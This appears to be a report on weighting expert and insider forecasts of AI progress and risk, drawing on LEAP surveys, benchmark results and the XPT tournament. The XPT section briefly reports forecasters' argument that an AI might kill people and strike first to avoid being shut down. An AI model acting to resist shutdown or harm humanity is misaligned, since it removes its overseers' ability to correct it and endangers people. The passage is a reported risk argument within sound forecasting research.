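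Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, measured errors as a percentage of the true value. For the median panel of the 49, the average error was 84% with equal weights and between 55% and 74% with four versions of performance weights. Half of the experts with the smallest percentage error in their panel had calibration scores of 0.02 or less, so experts with the most accurate single estimates often give unreliable ranges. An organiser should decide whether the client needs accurate single estimates or reliable ranges before choosing how to score the panel.

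### Few seeds and concentrated weight

With only ten or so seed questions, a different selection could give the weight to different experts. In the Dutch rent panel, Cooke and Goossens removed the 16 seed questions one at a time. For eight of them, the removal changed the combined forecast by about as much as the experts differed from each other.

The weights were even less stable for a 2018 panel on melting ice sheets, which had 20 experts and 16 seed questions. Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights for all 560 training sets of 13 seeds. Eight experts received some weight in at least one set. For seven of them, the weight ranged from 0 to 100%, depending on which three seeds were left out. Cooke and colleagues accept that their tests support the method in general but can't validate any one panel's weights.

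Cooke and colleagues used a shuffling test to answer the charge that the scores are mostly noise. They randomly reassigned the panel's answers to each seed question among its experts, so that every "scrambled" expert had a mixture of different people's answers, and repeated this 1,000 times per panel. If the experts differed only by luck, only two or three of the 49 panels should have an average calibration score above the 95th percentile of their scrambled versions, but 20 did. Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck may explain the differences in about a fifth of panels.

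This is strong evidence that some experts are consistently better than others on a given set of seed questions, but weaker evidence that they are better on the target questions. One mistaken belief can spoil someone's answers to a whole set of related seed questions without affecting their answers on other subjects.

Critics also object that the classical model often gives one or two people all the weight. Cooke and colleagues can answer that this hasn't made the forecasts worse. In the 49 studies, performance weights typically scored 2.0 times as high as equal weights on the test sets when a single expert received all the weight, and 1.4 times as high when several shared it. Concentrating the weight seems to have worked best where one expert was outstanding.

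But accuracy may not be the client's only aim. Cooke and Goossens distinguish the classical model from "political consensus", in which the organiser puts equal numbers of experts from each interested group on a panel and weights them equally. European and American nuclear regulators used equal weights for this reason in their joint studies of reactor accidents. If a government has promised AI companies and their critics an equal say, it can't give all the weight to one person from either side based on ten seed questions, even if that person is the best forecaster.

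An organiser can also keep weight from concentrating on a few experts by dropping the cut-off that gives poorly calibrated experts no weight. In Nane and Cooke's comparison, dropping it from the version that adjusts weights for each question reduced the median error from 60% to 55%, but also lowered the median calibration score from 0.64 to 0.49. Without the cut-off, the proof that honest answers earn the best score in the long run no longer applies.

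### Whether seeds measure expertise

Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, argued that unequal weights are unlikely to bring significant benefits because a reliable and valid measure of expertise is so hard to construct. Seed questions test how well people express uncertainty as well as how much they know. An AI company's engineer who has never estimated a 5% quantile may therefore get less weight than a superforecaster who knows much less about AI. The lower weight could be right if the target question requires the same skill, but an hour of training might work better.

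In a reply with the same main title, *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), Cooke complained that the critics had ignored a large public dataset on expert performance. Bolger and Rowe answered in *There is Data, and then there is Data* (2015) that only experiments could settle the matter. In such an experiment, researchers might randomly assign experts to panels, combine their forecasts with both performance weights and equal weights, and wait for the answers to the target questions. In the commissioned studies, by contrast, analysts who had already chosen the classical model also helped to choose the seed questions.

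The evidence from seed questions favors Cooke. Performance weights have usually beaten equal weights on seed questions that were not used to set the weights, and the data are public. But the test questions came from the same lists as the training questions, so tests that use only seed questions have not resolved Bolger and Rowe's doubt about whether experts who score well on them know more about the target questions.

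Nane and Cooke's results give another reason to choose seeds carefully. For each expert and seed in the ice-sheet study, they calculated where the true value fell within the expert's distribution. Differences between questions explained 55% of the variation in these positions, and differences between experts explained less than 2%. Some true values were surprisingly high or low for nearly everyone. Experts can still have very different calibration scores, because those scores exaggerate small differences that persist over many questions. But a few unusual seeds could strongly affect the ranking.

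### The gain and the cost on the Great Barrier Reef

In *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues applied performance weights to the Great Barrier Reef forecasts that Hemming's team had collected with the IDEA protocol. They used the second-round answers of 58 participants, in eight groups, to 13 questions about future monitoring results. They converted each person's lowest, best and highest values into 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles and compared six ways of combining them.

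The middle group's combined score was 0.41 with equal weights, and 0.50 or 0.60 with the two versions of performance weighting that use a cut-off. Averaging the quantiles, as users of the IDEA protocol usually do, scored 0.14. An organiser could therefore get the larger improvement, from 0.14 to 0.41, without measuring any expert's performance.

As in the engineering studies, the additional gain came from narrower forecasts. Equal weights and the versions with a cut-off had the same median calibration score, 0.36. For some groups, the weighted best estimates were less accurate than those of the group's median member. Hemming and colleagues scored the forecasts on the same seed questions they used to set the weights, so the gain on new questions would probably be smaller.

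Performance weights take more work than equal weights. Someone has to write suitable seed questions and have specialists review them, and the experts have to spend time on questions whose answers the client doesn't need. In this case the experts were volunteers, and all 13 questions were about the reef's future, so the seeds cost little extra. An organiser who pays experts by the hour would have to decide whether narrower ranges are worth more than additional panelists or a longer discussion.

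Hemming and colleagues conclude that performance weights are not guaranteed to improve on equal weights and that the choice belongs to the decision-makers. They think the main benefit of seed questions is that the result can be checked. If equal weights score best on the seed questions, the organiser can use equal weights and show readers why. A panel on AI risk could benefit in the same way even if it never uses seed questions to set weights.

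### Status and selected crowds

Organisers who don't test their experts often rely on reputation. In the six panels mentioned earlier, which Mark Burgman and colleagues described in 2011, the experts agreed about who would do well on a set of questions, but their predictions were a poor guide to who did. Some individuals on the Great Barrier Reef panel beat their group's average, but nobody could have picked them out by their credentials. Cooke wrote in the magazine Resources that good forecasting doesn't correlate with citations or status.

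These findings come from other fields, but they don't support weighting an AI panel by job title. A company's chief scientist may have information that others lack, which is a reason to include that person on the panel, but seniority alone doesn't justify giving them more weight than a junior colleague.

Past accuracy is a better guide, and organisers can use it without the classical model. In *The Wisdom of Select Crowds* (2014), Albert Mannes, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick ranked people by the accuracy of their recent judgements and took a plain average of the top few, usually five. In simulations and on 90 existing data sets, averaging everyone worked badly when a few people were much better than the rest, and relying on the person with the best record worked badly when people were similar or the record was short. The average of the top five did well in both situations.

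In a 2015 paper, David Budescu and Eva Chen proposed another way to choose the crowd. For each past question, they compared the crowd's score with and without each person. They then kept only the people whose presence usually improved the score, and weighted them by how much they improved it. With 1,233 people forecasting almost 200 current events, this method beat both a plain average and weights based on each person's own accuracy. Results were similar for economic forecasts collected by the European Central Bank.

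Weighting panelists by contribution instead of accuracy, as Budescu and Chen do, might give more weight to an insider with rare knowledge. A panelist who is right when the others are wrong adds a lot to the crowd, even with a mediocre average score, whereas being right about easy questions that everyone gets right adds nothing. But Budescu and Chen had far more questions than an AI panel could ask in a single session, and a handful of seed questions would give very noisy estimates of anyone's contribution.

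Colson and Cooke note that selecting superforecasters amounted to giving no weight to the other 98% of participants in the forecasting tournament. The superforecasters were chosen mostly for their accuracy on geopolitical questions, so this supports using track records but doesn't by itself show that they deserve more weight than AI specialists on questions about AI.

### When weighting pays

For performance weights to help, the experts must first differ in skill. In Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, the best expert's calibration was the strongest predictor of how much the weights helped. In the larger set of 49, the typical ratio was 2.1 if the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5 and 1.2 if it was lower. The number of experts and the number of seeds made little difference, but few of the studies had more than about 20 seeds, so this doesn't show that a handful is enough.

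A simple model shows why skill, the number of seed questions and their relevance all matter. Suppose two forecasters make unbiased, uncorrelated errors with variances *a* and *b*, where *a* is smaller. Equal weights give their average forecast an error variance of (*a* + *b*)/4. The ideal weights, *b*/(*a* + *b*) for the better forecaster and *a*/(*a* + *b*) for the other, reduce it to *ab*/(*a* + *b*). If the organiser swaps these weights by mistake, the variance rises to (*a*³ + *b*³)/(*a* + *b*)².

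If the typical errors are 10 and 20 percentage points, *a* is 100 and *b* is 400. The variance is 125 with equal weights, 80 with the ideal weights and 260 with the weights reversed. Reversing the weights therefore adds 135 to the variance, three times the 45 that the ideal weights remove, so the organiser has to identify the better forecaster more than 75% of the time to beat equal weights. This threshold is the same for any unequal values of *a* and *b*.

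The smaller the difference, the more seeds the organiser needs to reach that threshold. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution and the organiser chooses the person with the smaller squared errors on the seeds. If one person's typical error is twice the other's, the organiser will choose the better forecaster about 98% of the time with ten unrelated seeds. If it is only 20% larger, the organiser will do so about 71% of the time with ten seeds, which isn't enough, and about 79% of the time with 20.

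The seeds also have to resemble the target. Suppose the person who is truly better on the seeds' subject is also better on the target only three times out of four. Even with ten seeds and a twofold difference in skill, the organiser then gives the larger weight to the person who is better on the target only 74% of the time, and equal weights do slightly better than performance weights.

Smaller adjustments are safer. Weights halfway between equal and ideal beat equal weights if the organiser identifies the better forecaster more than 62.5% of the time. In the example, these weights are 65% and 35% instead of 80% and 20%. An organiser with good seeds but some doubt about their relevance could use such weights.

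## Checking each group's record on AI questions

Weighting groups differently changes a combined forecast only when the groups disagree, and improves it only when one group is more accurate. Organisers have now asked several groups enough of the same AI questions to check both conditions. The groups' typical answers have mostly been similar, and on several questions with known answers they were all wrong in the same direction.

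LEAP is the largest source of such comparisons. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute invited highly cited computer scientists, leading economists, technical staff of AI companies and think tank researchers to join. By November 2025, 339 experts had completed at least one survey: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute also recruited 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. About once a month, panelists get five or six questions, each with written rules for deciding the answer. The median expert spends 44 minutes on a survey and the median superforecaster 90, although experts earn about $167 per survey and superforecasters about $83. Prizes for accuracy give both groups a reason to report what they believe.

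The four kinds of expert gave much the same forecasts. Of 408 comparisons between them, 32 (7.8%) showed statistically significant differences, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance alone. Murphy and colleagues think this casts doubt on the popular idea that economists are sceptical about AI and company staff are optimistic.

But that finding is weak evidence about insiders. Only 20 of the 76 people in the industry group worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Staff of the top AI companies made up 18% of the people invited but only 8% of those who answered. The institute gave more weight to the staff who did answer, but this can't recover the opinions of those who didn't, and it left the weighting out of its significance tests. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, were twice as common among respondents as among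 invitees, though correcting for that barely changed the results.

The groups are also too small for a standard test to reliably detect modest differences. With 76 people in each of two groups, the test will usually detect a difference only if a random member of one group gives a higher forecast than a random member of the other at least 63% of the time. Between LEAP's experts and superforecasters, that figure averaged about 55%. The test would miss a gap of that size between company staff and economists more than four times out of five.

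Superforecasters expected significantly less progress than experts in 26% of forecasts and significantly more in 4%. The other differences were not significant. A few of the gaps were large. The median expert thought driverless cars would provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, compared with 8% for the median superforecaster. Superforecasters expected drugs discovered with AI to make up 45% of new drug sales in 2040, while experts expected 25%. The public expected less progress than experts in 71% of forecasts.

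Forecasts differed far more between individuals than between groups. A quarter of the experts gave AI more than an 81% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it less than 30%. An organiser can therefore change a combined forecast much more by choosing which individuals to trust than by choosing between professions.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in economic forecasts by academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The median respondent in each group expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year, compared with the 2.0% that government agencies and private forecasters typically project for the medium run. Because the five medians are identical, weighting them differently would not change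 their average.

When the question assumed rapid AI progress, the economists instead expected growth of 3.5% a year and a fall in the share of adults in the labour force from 62% to 55% by 2050. Karger and colleagues traced most of the experts' disagreement about the long run to different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. Disagreement about how soon such AI would arrive mattered less, much as in the XPT. But the survey attracted only 27 people from the AI industry after some 2,200 invitations, so it too could miss a real difference between insiders and everyone else.

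### Company leaders and company staff

The heads of AI companies predicted much faster progress than these panels did. In January 2025 Dario Amodei expected AI that is "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Sam Altman of OpenAI thought AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Elon Musk wrote in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. Demis Hassabis said in August 2025 that AGI might take five to ten years.

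LEAP's experts expected less disruption than Amodei, who said in May 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. The median expert expected the number of white-collar jobs to grow by 2% by the end of 2030, below the 6.8% that recent trends imply. The average expert also expected only 23% of panelists to say in 2030 that progress had been "rapid". *Explaining a subtle but important error in the leap survey* pointed out that the institute had first reported this share of votes as a probability.

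Murphy and colleagues accept that they can't directly compare the leaders' claims with LEAP's questions. Leaders rarely give a probability or define their terms, and a statement that AI "could" raise unemployment is compatible with almost any outcome. Four chief executives are also a poor sample of insiders, because they have more reason than their engineers to impress investors and because newspapers repeat their boldest remarks.

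Anthropic has published a much larger survey of insiders, conducted among its own staff. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the employees who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the samples as 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults, surveyed in August 2026.

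More than half of the Anthropic employees thought that by 2030 AI could take over at least four fifths of their current work, while only 5% of American workers expected this of their own jobs. The employees also reported larger gains already, with 59% saying that a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 26% of American adults who use AI at work. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues therefore think the groups disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do. The experts in the economic study, by contrast, disagreed mainly about the consequences.

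The gap between 91% and 39% may overstate the disagreement, because those figures are shares of people, not probabilities. Suppose people say they "expect" a discovery if they give it more than a 50% chance, and that probabilities within each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. An average of 70% among staff and 46% among the public would then produce these shares. That 24-point gap is still large, but it is less than half the 52-point gap between the shares.

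Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it published the survey about a month before its stock-market listing. The survey can't show whether Anthropic's staff know more or joined because they already believed in rapid progress. It also compares insiders with the general public, who wouldn't be on an expert panel, so it doesn't show how far insiders differ from academics or superforecasters.

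### Scoring the forecasts against results

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, compared the groups' forecasts with what happened over about 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were only a little too optimistic. By his reckoning, anyone who assumed that events the leaders predicted within six months would take six to 18 months would have done well.

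Todd chose the questions himself, and had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. That gives him some interest in finding that sceptics did badly, though he also lists his own misses. Most of his figures match their sources, but some need correcting or support a weaker conclusion than his.

Todd's clearest case is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. In the summer of 2025, the median LEAP expert forecast a top score of 75% by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public 50%. Only 23% of the experts expected a score of 90% or more by then. Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, recorded 40.7% at the end of 2025, which matches Todd's figure. Todd puts the score at 94% by September 2026, so AI passed the experts' median forecast for 2030 more than four years early.

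Todd seems to have misdated his own forecast on this question, though. He says he predicted 32% for the end of 2026, but LEAP asked about 1 January of 2026, 2028 and 2031, so his 32% was probably for the end of 2025. If so, he was about nine points too low rather than about sixty.

LiveCodeBench Pro tests models on difficult programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 forecast that the top score on the hard problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented below the institute's post that the hard set had only 15 problems. The best earlier models had each solved one of them, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' forecast for 2026 was equivalent to about two. Todd gives a score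 of 53% for the end of 2025, which would be eight of the 15. Neither source explains the difference, but even the lower score is more than double the forecast for 2026.

METR measures the length of the software tasks AI can complete, where length is the time a human expert would need. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts, made in April and May 2026, of the longest task a model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Experts forecast 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd dates this result to April, probably because the model came out then.

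On that question superforecasters were slightly ahead of experts, which doesn't fit Todd's ranking. The question also shows how little weighting can do to correct a mistake that every group makes. Todd forecasts six hours for the end of the year, which he says looks on track. If he is right, all three groups' forecasts will have been at least two and a half hours too low, while the largest gap between them was half an hour.

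Company revenue also grew faster than superforecasters expected. Todd writes that they forecast a combined $90 billion of annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve) for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026, and that it had reached $100 billion by July, according to Epoch AI's data. His own forecast of $225 billion, for a broader set of companies, may be too high.

Todd's figures on AI at work are less convincing. He says that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and that the true share was 5.7%. But LEAP had shown panelists a starting share of 2%, from a draft study whose authors later revised their estimates. Murphy and colleagues now put the starting share at 4.1%. Panelists who answered 4% were expecting AI use to double. If the 5.7% comes from the revised series, use grew by about 40%, so these panelists overestimated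 the growth. They underestimated the level because LEAP had given them an outdated baseline.

Most forecasters, including Todd, also correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. The clear underestimates were of benchmark scores and revenue. A single faster-than-expected trend in AI capabilities would produce both, by raising scores on all the benchmarks and helping to sell the products. A dozen such misses may therefore provide little more information than two or three, as with overlapping seed questions.

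Todd's evidence is stronger for his claim that most people underestimated AI's capabilities than for his ranking of the groups. The XPT gives the ranking some support because superforecasters underestimated progress on its AI benchmarks more than domain experts did, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. But that tournament took place in 2022, and forecasters can learn from their mistakes.

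### Forecasts about mathematics

Researchers who publish at the main AI conferences have the longest record of forecasts. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 of them when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined answer gave a 50% chance of this happening by about 2061. In the 2023 survey, the date was 2047. The 2016 respondents also expected AI to write a good high-school essay by about 2026, but ChatGPT could do that in 2022.

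Forecasts in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers were much further off. Todd reports that their median date for AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem of Millennium Prize difficulty was about 2054. OpenAI published a solution to one of the prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, about 28 years before that date. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, in the newsletter Understanding AI (2026), reports that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, another of the prize problems. Alpöge released the proof on 20 November, and the community that maintains the proof-checking language Lean certified it as correct the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

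LEAP's experts were closer, although they answered an easier question. In August and September 2025, they forecast whether AI would solve a Millennium problem or "substantially assist" in solving one. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives median probabilities of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, which implies a 50% chance by the late 2030s. Superforecasters, the public and every category of expert gave similar answers.

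This may be the biggest surprise in the record so far, but it offers no reason to prefer one group. The typical insider, academic and superforecaster would all receive a Brier score of about 0.81, which is the score for a 10% forecast when the event happens. Scores would vary more among individuals. A quarter of the experts gave at least a 50% chance by 2030 and would score 0.25 or better on that date, while the bottom quarter gave 10% or less.

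Many panelists with low forecasts pointed out that the prize rules require at least two years between publication of a solution and an award, which they thought made a "yes" by 2027 or 2030 almost impossible, whatever AI achieved. Others doubted that language models could produce new mathematical ideas at all. A low forecast could therefore come from misjudging the question's terms or from misjudging AI, so an organiser should read the written reasons before using scores on such a question to set weights.

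In their reasons, panelists also differed over how to treat a statement by an insider. In January 2025 Hassabis said that Google DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, within "a year or year and a half". Panelists with high forecasts treated this as strong evidence, while those with low forecasts mostly ignored it or dismissed it as corporate talk. One panelist with a low forecast instead quoted the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about any of the problems.

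The problem Hassabis meant was Navier–Stokes. OpenAI, a rival, published a solution 20 months after he spoke, about two months after the end of his range. His forecast was still far closer than that of the outsider with no product to sell. This is a single case, and the president's view was common among mathematicians, but it illustrates how discounting all insiders would have led the panel to underweight the better forecast.

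### Medians that were close and claims that came late

Some forecasters predicted benchmark progress well. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked its readers to forecast the year ahead, and 421 people took part. Epoch AI scored their forecasts.

| Measure | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
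| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking puzzles | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, but the one for SWE-Bench Verified was too high. The participants had volunteered through social media and a newsletter, and they were not typical of any group on an expert panel. 73% reported some professional or academic experience with AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. As a group, they expected faster progress than almost anyone else, yet they underestimated revenue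 by nearly half.

Part of their success on FrontierMath was luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the top score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was around 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high after it. These errors offset each other in the pooled forecast of 40%. News like this can also distort a comparison between groups if one answers a week later than the other.

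The revenue question, like LEAP's question about work, had an outdated baseline. The baseline of $4.7 billion relied on an August 2024 figure for OpenAI, but the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple. Even tripling from the correct baseline would have given only $19.2 billion, so correcting it would have removed less than a quarter of the error.

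Participants also gave a range that they were 80% sure would contain each answer. Across the seven questions in the table, an average of 77% of the ranges contained the answer, from 87% for SWE-Bench Verified down to 58% for revenue. The participants were much better calibrated than most of the specialists in Cooke's studies, but they all answered the same seven questions, so the average depends on only seven outcomes.

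The survey's participants did worse on questions about danger than on questions about benchmarks. OpenAI rated its models' risks on a scale from low to critical, and the survey asked whether it would raise its ratings in three categories during the year. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score of these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Three quarters of the participants gave more than a 10% chance that human-level machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction, so even a group this worried about AI underestimated how soon OpenAI would report a higher biological risk. However, three questions are very few, and OpenAI decided the answers itself.

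Company leaders have also made predictions that clearly failed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned record, had graded five predictions by early September 2026 and marked four wrong. Three of the four came from company leaders: Amodei predicted that AI would soon write 90% of code, Musk that it would be smarter than any person by the end of 2025, and Altman that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The one correct prediction was that AI would earn a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The site covers the most prominent predictions, which are probably bolder than what the same people would write on a confidential form.

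Todd would probably call some of these claims late rather than wrong, but his rule is generous. It lets a prediction take up to three times as long as its author said, an extension that forecasters on a panel don't get. Musk made his prediction in December 2024 for the end of 2025, so under that rule nobody could mark it wrong until the end of 2027.

More detailed predictions allow a fairer test. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI progress month by month up to superintelligence. One of its authors, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised the figure to about 75% in July 2026, and Todd cites a later post from the same group for a range of 70% to 90%. Although they were grading their own work, they still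 found that it had predicted progress too fast. The scenario underestimated revenue, however. It put the leading company's annualised revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion, according to Todd.

The boldest insiders and former insiders have mostly expected AI capabilities to arrive earlier than they did, while most panels have expected them later. Averaging forecasts helps most when forecasters err in opposite directions, which is a reason to include both kinds on a panel even if neither has a good record alone.

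### How the groups have changed since 2025

Superforecasters' estimates of AI's effect on society have moved closer to experts'. In its first survey, LEAP asked how large that effect would be by 2040, on a scale the forecaster Nate Silver devised for ranking technologies. The scale puts credit cards at level 7 (a "technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8, and agriculture at level 9. The institute repeated the question in April and May 2026. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which narrowed the gap from 0.36 to 0.17. The public's average hardly changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

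About three quarters of individuals stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. But the most common first choice among superforecasters moved from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century", which was already the more common choice among experts.

The 2026 survey also asked when AGI would arrive, defining it as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour. In both groups, the median panelist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047.

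Those dates apply only if AGI arrives this century, so the overall chance of AGI by then is below 50%. An expert who holds both median views gives a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5) by 2050. The same expert reaches 50% overall between 2050 and 2065, the experts' 75% date, because that requires a conditional probability of 62.5%. The three-year gap between groups is also small compared with the typical expert's own uncertainty, which runs from a 25% chance by 2039 to a 75% chance by 2065. LEAP did not collect this date in 2025, so we can't tell whether superforecasters used to give a later one than experts.

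Superforecasters gave the earliest dates on two narrower questions as well.

| Median forecast of when AI will | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| beat superforecasters on ForecastBench | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

ForecastBench compares the forecasting accuracy of AI systems and people. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment objects to the Forecasting Research Institute's description of superforecasters as "bullish" on this question and says the full report is more nuanced. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a stake in how soon AI replaces them. Later in 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems were about as accurate as the superforecasters, with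 no convincing evidence that any system was better. If AI pulls ahead before 2028, all three groups will have predicted it too late, and the superforecasters will have been the closest.

These changes limit how an organiser can use old scores. An organiser who saw how far superforecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks in 2022 might give them less weight or move all their dates earlier. Doing this to their 2026 forecasts would correct for a caution that many of them seem to have already reduced. Comparisons between groups are also unfair if one group answered before a major model release and the other after. An organiser should put the same question to insiders and outsiders in the same week, record the date, and ask again within a year.

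## Deciding whether a short-run record counts for long-run risk

Forecasters have mostly been scored on questions that resolved within a few years, but the target question may concern 2100. An organiser who weights people by their records assumes that those who accurately forecast next year's benchmark scores will also be better at judging whether AI will kill everyone this century. The XPT provides the best evidence on that assumption so far, because the same people answered both kinds of question and some of the short-run questions have now resolved.

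### The tournament and its forecasts for 2100

The XPT ran from June to October 2022, so its 169 participants made their last forecasts a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI, and the rest in biological, nuclear or climate risks or in long-run risks generally. The AI specialists came from both industrial and academic laboratories, so we can't tell from the results what the insiders alone forecast.

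*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) describes the four stages. Participants first forecast alone. They then joined online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their forecasts after discussion. Next, the organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts for a second round of argument and revision. Finally, members of the merged teams saw what other teams had forecast and written, and could revise once more. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the process.

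The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions that would resolve by 2024 or 2030. For questions about later years, they rewarded participants who correctly predicted others' forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring. They also gave prizes for well-argued written reasons.

Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute published the median forecasts for AI. A catastrophe here means AI killing more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction includes any fall in the population below 5,000.

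| Event and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

Other accounts give slightly different numbers. Karger's "about 0.3%" for the superforecasters is a loose approximation of 0.38%. Hadshar's introduction lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, so the two group sizes must have been swapped. The 1% and 6% figures are for extinction from any cause. The experts' 3% for AI is the median of forecasts from only 29 people.

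A follow-up survey asked participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' figure was still six times as high, so the groups must disagree about what happens after AGI arrives. Participants with low forecasts argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, that an AI would have little reason to hunt down people in remote places, and that humans would defend themselves. Those with high forecasts replied that an AI could choose among many methods, might strike first to avoid being shut down, and would need to succeed only once. Forecasting benchmark scores doesn't test judgement on these points.

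Months of argument changed few participants' minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that participants mainly looked for evidence that confirmed their beliefs, because forecasts for more distant dates carry less risk of an embarrassing score. They note that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. A more charitable explanation is that these people may sincerely expect AI to become dangerous only once it is far more capable.

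Participants gave more mundane reasons in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. They debated in written threads, sometimes waited more than a week for a reply, and barely got to know their teammates, who mostly went by anonymous usernames. One reader cited dropout rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts, so some superforecasters may have had few experts left to debate.

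### Scores on 38 questions

The Forecasting Research Institute later scored the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

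The groups' results differed more on AI. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to four outcomes that occurred, as reported by the Forecasting Research Institute. The first three outcomes are scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
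| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

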